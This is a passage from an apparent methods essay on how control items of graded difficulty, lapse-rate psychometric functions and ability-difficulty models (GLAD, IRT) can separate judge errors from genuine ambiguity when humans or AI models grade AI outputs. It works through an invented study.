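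Medical researchers call a version of this problem *spectrum bias*. It arises when they evaluate a diagnostic test on people who are plainly ill or plainly healthy, then use it on patients whose condition is less clear. For example, a blood test might detect 95% of advanced cancers but 50% of early ones. A trial that included only advanced cases would give a detection rate of 95%, but in a clinic where 70% of the cancers are early, the test would detect about 64%.

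The healthy group can cause the same kind of error. Clinic patients without cancer often have some other illness that may set off the test, while healthy volunteers don't. Similarly, a sound AI report can look suspicious, perhaps because the agent used an unfamiliar but valid statistical method. If the known-good outputs all had conventional methods and tidy results, judges would look less prone to false rejections than they are.

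### Ambiguous items and mistakes

According to the model fitted by Chew and colleagues, an annotator had roughly a 6% chance of an "error" on an unambiguous pair of sentences and a 35% chance on an ambiguous one. This looks like direct evidence that error rates on easy items don't hold for hard ones. The probability of an "error" was about six times as high on ambiguous pairs, although the odds were about nine times as high.

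Most of the remaining difference could come from how the researchers defined the two terms. Four annotators said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, and said which ones made sense. Chew and colleagues called a pair ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and they treated the label accepted most often as correct.

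On an unambiguous pair, an annotator was marked wrong only for giving a label that nobody, including that annotator, later accepted. On an ambiguous pair, at least one person had accepted a second label, but any annotator who had chosen it was still marked wrong. These definitions would produce many more "errors" on ambiguous pairs even if the annotators were equally careful with both.

The relationship reversed when the researchers counted an error only if annotators later rejected their own label. The odds of an error were then about two thirds as high for ambiguous pairs as for unambiguous ones. Chew and colleagues take this to mean that annotators considered their choices on ambiguous pairs coherent. That may be right, but the definitions also affect the result, because an annotator who stands by an unusual label helps make the pair ambiguous, while one who rejects it helps make the pair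 unambiguous. People are also poor judges of their own skill errors, since they probably still lack the same knowledge two months later.

Neither result shows whether people make more mistakes on hard items. To find out, one group of people would have to decide which items are ambiguous, and another group would have to label them. In the study, sentence length and the number of words that the two sentences shared predicted almost none of the errors, so control items matched to real ones on such features may still differ from them in difficulty.

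### When control items overstate the error rate

Control items can also make judges look worse than they are. The Houston Forensic Science Center secretly inserted 376 prints into its examiners' casework over two years. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) reports that the examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but concluded that 41% of the prints had no match even though the right finger was in the database.

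The 41% figure from the control prints covers the whole process, including the search software, so it is a poor guide to the examiners' own mistakes. The examiners compared each print only with the candidates that the software returned, and the right finger was among the top ten only 41.7% of the time. When the software did return it, the examiners missed it only twice. Poor-quality prints were 4.7 times as likely as good ones to lead to a wrong conclusion, but it is unclear how much of that difference is due to the examiners, because poor prints probably make the search harder too.

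A judge of AI outputs could miss a planted flaw because the review form left out the data needed to find it. If few flaws in the real outputs depend on missing data, the error rate from the control items would be too high for the real outputs.

Planted flaws can also be too trivial. The subtle general issues that Zubeldia and colleagues planted included typos. An AI reviewer that noticed a typo but didn't think it worth mentioning would count as having missed it. In the invented study, a judge who passes a report whose only flaw is a typo has given the right verdict, so such a report should never be among the known-bad outputs.

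Litvak and *Tampered ML* both selected control items for difficulty, which will usually overstate the error rate on ordinary work. Koehler and Liu tested examiners on close pairs of fingerprints, which are harder than most comparisons, so their error rates of 15.9% and 28.1% show how often examiners can err on hard comparisons, not on typical ones. They call for repeating the study with a representative selection of close pairs from database searches.

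Judges may also take less care over control items that look pointless. Someone who has spent an hour on reports that a hospital will use might skim one about an obviously fictional survey. Making control items hard to tell apart from real ones removes most of this difference. The radiologists in the breast-screening study missed more cancers in daily work than in the test session, so if they took more care over real patients, the effect was too weak to prevent this.

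### What the bias does to the estimate of ambiguity

Control items usually give too low an error rate, because researchers discard candidates when experts can defend both verdicts, and experts dispute hard items more often than easy ones. In *Tampered ML*, reviewers rated as valid 93% of the pairs that strong AI models could solve, but only 66% of the pairs that all three of the strongest models had missed. Any careful check for indisputable verdicts will therefore remove a larger share of the hard items. Control items can also give too high an error rate, mostly because of choices that researchers can avoid, such as withholding evidence from the judges or planting flaws that don't matter.

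If the only problem is that error rates on easy items don't hold for hard ones, the researchers in the invented study should treat 28% as an upper limit on the ambiguous share, because this problem usually inflates the estimate. Shared errors, or a shared habit of passing ambiguous outputs, would mean the true share is higher. These biases have different causes, so researchers can't assume they cancel out.

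The size of the bias also depends on which mistakes become more common. Most of the evidence concerns missed flaws, which can cause disagreement only on bad outputs. If half of the clear outputs in the invented study are bad, a false acceptance rate of 24% would be enough to explain all of the disagreement, even with false rejections still at 4%. The strongest AI reviewers in Zubeldia and colleagues' study missed more than 24% of subtle errors. The experts in the EduPanel study also missed more than 24% of the planted scores, even when those scores were four points off.

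If only 10% of the outputs are bad, mistakes would cause disagreement on about 12% of outputs, even if the judges guessed at random on every bad one. At least a third of the outputs would have to be bad for missed flaws to account for the full 22%.

When most outputs are good, the false rejection rate matters more. With 10% of the clear outputs bad and the control rates of 4% and 8%, the ambiguous share is about 33%. If the judges wrongly failed 10% of good outputs, which is how often the EduPanel experts objected to correct scores, the ambiguous share would fall to 13%. A false rejection rate of 13% would explain all the disagreement. Researchers have planted flaws of different sizes to see which ones judges miss, but there is much less evidence on how often judges reject sound work that looks wrong.

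## Using control items of graded difficulty

The 28% estimate in the invented study relies on control items that were mostly easy, so errors on harder outputs may be misclassified as ambiguity. Researchers can correct for this by adding control items that are hard but have clear answers, measuring the error rate at several levels of difficulty, and applying each rate to real outputs of similar difficulty.

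### A floor of lapses and a part that grows

Perception researchers have long measured errors in this way. In a typical experiment, a person watches for a faint pattern on a screen, and the researchers vary how faint it is. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, describe the person's performance as

ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the strength of the pattern and ψ is the probability that the person reports seeing it. *F* describes how well the person's eyes and brain pick up the pattern, and rises from 0 to 1 as the pattern gets stronger. γ is how often the person reports a pattern when there is nothing to see. λ is the *lapse rate*, the share of patterns the person misses however strong they are, perhaps because of a blink.

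The same formula can describe a judge looking for flaws in AI outputs. Let *x* be how easy a flaw is to find and ψ the probability that the judge fails the output. Then γ is the false rejection rate, and λ is the false acceptance rate for flaws that nobody could miss by looking. For a flaw of any other kind, the false acceptance rate is

1 − ψ(*x*) = λ + (1 − γ − λ)(1 − *F*(*x*))

The first term is a minimum that applies to every flaw, and the second grows as flaws get harder to find. In the invented study, γ is 4% and λ is 8%, so the judges will wrongly pass a flaw 16.8% of the time if its *F* is 0.9 and 52% of the time if its *F* is 0.5.

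Easy items estimate only the floor, λ, because *F* is close to 1 for an obvious flaw, which makes the second term close to 0. A thousand easy items would give a very precise estimate of λ but no information about how fast errors increase with difficulty.

Leaving out the easy items causes a different problem. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who completes six blocks of about 50 trials and gets every trial right at the strongest setting. If the observer instead blinks on the last of those trials and guesses wrong, the slope of a curve that assumes no lapses falls from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve that allows for lapses gives a lapse rate of 1.4% and a slope of 1.062. Similarly, researchers who assume that competent judges never slip would mistake one careless verdict for evidence about skill.

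Wichmann and Hill capped the lapse rate at 6% and thought that an observer who lapsed more often needed encouragement or replacement. The judges in the invented study exceed 6% on known-bad outputs, but that cap may be too strict for them, because a person has more chances to slip when reading a long report than when watching for a flash on a screen.

Including a lapse rate in the formula isn't enough without the right data. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins reports that he could not reproduce Wichmann and Hill's finding that including it makes the estimates essentially unbiased. He found that substantial bias remained, especially when a computer chose each stimulus based on earlier answers. According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, the data contain almost no information about lapses if few trials are easy enough for near-perfect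 performance. A control set therefore needs easy items to measure the lowest error rate and harder ones to measure how errors increase with difficulty.

### Making items that are hard but clear

Planting a subtler flaw makes a control item harder. Zubeldia and colleagues planted mathematical errors in papers, ranging from a wrong sign on a minor term, through a wrong operator, to an equation that made no physical sense. An AI model made the edits, software checked each one, and the model had to try again if an edit failed.

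However, a wrong sign on a minor term may not be serious enough to fail a paper. For pass/fail judging, researchers should make the flaw harder to find while keeping it equally serious. In the survey analysis, the 500 duplicated responses make the conclusion equally unreliable however hard they are to spot. The easy version could show the same respondent numbers twice in a short table. The medium version could spread the duplicates through a data file. The hard version could also give them new respondent numbers, so that a judge would have to notice that the answers and timestamps match.

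Researchers can also use flaws that a judge can find only by following a long record of the agent's work. For example, an agent handling a customer's flight booking might read at step 14 that the ticket cannot be changed, then change it at step 60. Researchers can adjust the difficulty by varying the number of steps between reading the rule and breaking it, and the correct verdict stays clear because the rule forbids the change.

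A third source is work whose quality a later test or proof has settled. Code may look correct to most reviewers but fail when someone runs it on an unusual input, and a proof may look doubtful until software verifies every step. The right answers were similarly certain in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, where Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues paid people to say whether 100 computer-generated creatures called Greebles were male, with horns pointing up, or female, with horns pointing down. The pictures were only 48 pixels wide, so people had to look closely, but the researchers knew each creature's sex from how the pictures had been made.

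Known-good outputs need harder versions too, such as sound reports that use an unfamiliar method. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, in papers without planted errors, 30% of the strongest AI reviewers' complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their complaints about general issues. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often a reviewer would reject a sound paper. But they suggest that correct, unusual derivations would make good hard items.

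Each new item still has to pass the acceptance test described earlier, which will probably reject more candidates from the hard tier than from the easy one.

### A model of ability and difficulty

A hard item is harder for some judges than for others. Whitehill and colleagues built this into a model called GLAD, which stands for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. If judge *i* has ability α<sub>*i*</sub> and item *j* has easiness β<sub>*j*</sub>, the probability of a correct verdict is

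P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>*i*</sub>β<sub>*j*</sub></sup>)

The log odds of a correct verdict are the judge's ability, α, multiplied by the item's easiness, β. Difficulty is 1/β, so a higher β means an easier item, the opposite of its meaning in the model of Chew and colleagues. If αβ is 2.75, the judge errs 6% of the time. Halving either the ability or the easiness raises the error rate to 20%. If either is zero, the judge is guessing. A judge with negative ability usually gives the wrong verdict, perhaps after misunderstanding the instructions.

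Easy control items can miss the errors that labellers make on hard items. In one of Whitehill and colleagues' simulations, good labellers were right on 95% of hard images and bad ones on 54%, but both were right on every easy image. If their errors are independent, two bad labellers would disagree on about 50% of the hard images, or about 25% of all images if half are hard. Researchers who used only easy control images would measure an error rate of zero and, with the coin-flip assumption, conclude that half of the images were ambiguous, even though every image had one right label.

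GLAD doesn't account for lapses on easy items, because in the model the error rate of any judge with positive ability approaches zero as items get easier. It also can't describe an item that most competent judges get wrong, because a judge with positive ability is right at least half the time on any item. One such item is the mistaken claim about DNA in the biology video, which all 12 experts accepted.

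Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, use a more flexible model borrowed from educational testing:

P(correct) = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e<sup>−*d*(*a* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *a* is the judge's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *d* is how sharply the item separates strong judges from weak ones, and *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. Each judge has two abilities, which for AI outputs would be recognising good work and recognising bad work. If *g* is zero, the probability of a correct verdict falls towards zero as the item gets harder.

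Models that include item difficulty need many verdicts per item. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues compared six models on four datasets. They could not fit the models with item difficulty to the largest dataset because many of its items had too few labels. On another dataset, a model with both ability and difficulty matched 93% of the reference labels, as did a model with ability alone. The invented study has two verdicts per real output, far too few to estimate each output's difficulty.

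The main problem, which more judges wouldn't solve, is that both GLAD and the model of Han and colleagues assume that every item has one right answer. Either model, if fitted to the real outputs, would treat all 88 disagreements as errors. Researchers can use such a model on the control items, where the assumption holds, by fixing the known answers in advance. Whitehill and colleagues call this "clamping" and suggest that it may improve the other estimates.

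### Placing the real outputs on the same scale

To apply the error rate for each level of difficulty, researchers need to know how difficult the real outputs are. They shouldn't infer this from the judges' disagreement, because the reasoning would be circular. An output would count as hard because the judges disagreed on it, and the researchers would then use its hardness to explain the disagreement. Paun and colleagues point out that there is no agreed independent measure of an item's difficulty, so researchers have to combine several imperfect ones:

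- Length is easy to measure, for example as the number of steps in the agent's record or the number of claims in its report. But it was a poor predictor of errors in the study by Chew and colleagues.
- Time can show how much work an output needs. People outside the panel could record how long it takes to find and read the evidence for each main claim. The time they take to reach a verdict is less useful, because they may hesitate over an ambiguous output.
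- Expertise can go on a checklist. For example, does checking this report require knowledge of survey weights, or of a particular programming language?
- Ratings from people outside the panel can take account of features that the other measures miss. The raters should say how much skill and effort it would take to check the output, and separately whether they think the instructions settle the verdict. Otherwise they may rate ambiguous outputs as hard.

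The researchers should apply the same measures to the control items, without telling the raters which ones they are. They can then sort both kinds of item into tiers by the same score, since an item intended to be hard may turn out to be easy.

Researchers can also use the control items to test the difficulty score. If judges make no more errors on high-scoring items than on low-scoring ones, the score doesn't measure difficulty for these judges, and the researchers should choose another. Han and colleagues also suggest predicting difficulty from an item's features, such as the school grade of the textbook a question came from, but they did not test this.

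### The invented study with three tiers

The researchers in the invented study keep their original 100 control items as the easy tier. They add 50 medium and 50 hard items, half good and half bad, which adds at least 25 hours per judge. Raters outside the panel classify 30% of the real outputs as easy, 40% as medium and 30% as hard.

| Tier | Share of real outputs | Wrong control verdicts | Error rate (95% interval) | Expected error disagreement |
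|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 12 of 200 | 6% (3.5–10.2%) | 11.3% |
| Medium | 40% | 9 of 100 | 9% (4.8–16.2%) | 16.4% |
| Hard | 30% | 14 of 100 | 14% (8.5–22.1%) | 24.1% |

The last column uses the formula 2*e*(1 − *e*), with one error rate per tier for simplicity. Weighting the tiers by their share of the real outputs gives

0.30 × 11.3% + 0.40 × 16.4% + 0.30 × 24.1% = 17.2%

The judges disagreed on 22% of the real outputs, so the excess disagreement is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 10.8 before. If the judges split evenly on ambiguous outputs, the ambiguous share is

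(0.220 − 0.172) / (0.500 − 0.172) ≈ 15%

The estimated number of ambiguous outputs falls from about 111 to 59, although the judges' verdicts on the real outputs and their error rates on the easy items haven't changed.

The new estimate is probably closer to the truth, but less certain. With the same approximation as before, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 33%, so the study can no longer rule out that mistakes caused all of the disagreement. More control items would narrow the interval only to about 2–27%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from having just 400 real outputs.

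Mistakes in placing the real outputs matter less. The ambiguous share would be 11% if the true mix were 20/40/40, and 18% if it were 40/40/20.

Researchers can learn more by doing the calculation separately for each tier. Suppose the 88 disagreements consist of 14 on the 120 easy outputs, 32 on the 160 medium ones and 42 on the 120 hard ones. The ambiguous shares are then about 1%, 11% and 42%. That makes 69 ambiguous outputs, about 51 of them in the hard tier. The single calculation gave only 59 because it assumed that ambiguity was equally common in every tier, and so allowed for mistakes on too many hard outputs. Researchers who want to clarify the instructions also now know to look at the hard outputs first.

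### Items that are hard because they are ambiguous

In GLAD, even the best judge is right only half the time on an item of infinite difficulty. Whitehill and colleagues describe such an image as "very ambiguous". The model therefore treats ambiguity as extreme difficulty, and many verdicts on a very hard item look the same as many verdicts on an ambiguous one.

Comparing judges of different skill can partly distinguish hard items from ambiguous ones. More skilled judges should do better on a hard item with a clear answer, but skill doesn't help when both verdicts are defensible. In the model of Han and colleagues, an ambiguous item would probably have a low *d*. But the test needs judges with a wide range of skill, and even the best available judges may not be good enough for some clear items.

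For some tasks, researchers may be unable to make a hard item that is also clear. Whitehill and colleagues asked paid workers to judge whether each of 160 smiles was a real smile of enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes, or a social one. The task is difficult even for certified experts. The workers' majority vote matched two experts' labels on 72% of the faces, and GLAD's combined labels matched on 78%. The remaining differences may include mistakes by the workers, mistakes by the experts, and faces that do not contain enough information to decide. A sensor on the muscle could have settled the answer for new photographs, but no comparable measurement can show whether a flaw in a report is "serious".

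In such cases, the method gives only a range. If the researchers in the invented study couldn't make any hard-but-clear items, they would have error rates only for the easy and medium tiers. Judges probably err at least as often on hard outputs as on medium ones, so 9% is a reasonable lower limit for the hard tier. The ambiguous share would then be at most about 20%. It could also be zero, since mistakes would explain all of the disagreement if judges erred on 28% of the clear outputs in the hard tier. The researchers should therefore report a range of 0–20%, before allowing for chance.

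### Judging the same outputs again

Researchers can ask each judge to reassess some of the real outputs a few months later without seeing the earlier verdicts. A lapse is unlikely to happen twice on the same output, but a judge who lacks a skill or reads the instructions in a particular way will usually give the same verdict again.

Having judges assess some real outputs a second time gives an estimate of lapses on those outputs, so the researchers don't have to assume that judges lapse as often on real outputs as on control items. If two judges have the same lapse rate and would otherwise agree, lapses make them differ from each other about as often as each differs from their own earlier verdicts. Suppose that each judge in the invented study assesses 100 real outputs again and changes 12 verdicts. Lapses would then account for about 12 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement. In the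 three-tier calculation, all mistakes together account for 17.2 points, so about five points would come from skill errors and the remaining five from ambiguity.

These figures are rough. A judge who is torn between two readings of the instructions may choose a different one the second time, which the researchers would count as a lapse. Judges may also remember their first verdicts or have since learned more about the subject. Running an AI judge a second time mainly reveals random errors.

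A repeated verdict doesn't show whether the judge is wrong or has a defensible view, so researchers can also ask for reasons. In the dataset that Chew and colleagues analysed, annotators accepted about 90% of the labels and explanations they reviewed. Some reviewers were much stricter than others, and a reviewer one standard deviation more lenient than average had about three times the odds of accepting a label. Certain pairs also tended to accept each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues warn that this could reflect shared habits, shared training or a difference in expertise, so a colleague's acceptance is evidence that a verdict is defensible, but not proof.

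### What a study should report

A study that uses control items to estimate ambiguity should report the following:

- How the researchers certified the control items, who checked them, and how many candidates they discarded from each tier and why.
- How they made the harder items, how they placed the real outputs in tiers, and how the result changes with a different mix.
- The number of known-good and known-bad items in each tier, with the false rejections and false acceptances for each judge.
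- A 95% interval for each error rate, and how many control items both judges got wrong.
- The number of real outputs in each tier and how many the judges disagreed on.
- The break-even error rate next to the measured one. In the invented study, these are 12.6% and an average of 9.6%, so mistakes would explain all of the disagreement if the judges erred about a third more often than the graded control items suggest.
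- The ambiguous share as a range, with the assumptions behind it. In the invented study, the central estimate is 15%, with an interval of 0–33% due to chance. The estimate itself rises to 23% if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.21, and to 33% if the errors are independent but both judges pass 80% of ambiguous outputs.
- Any feedback that the judges received, and the results of any second judging.
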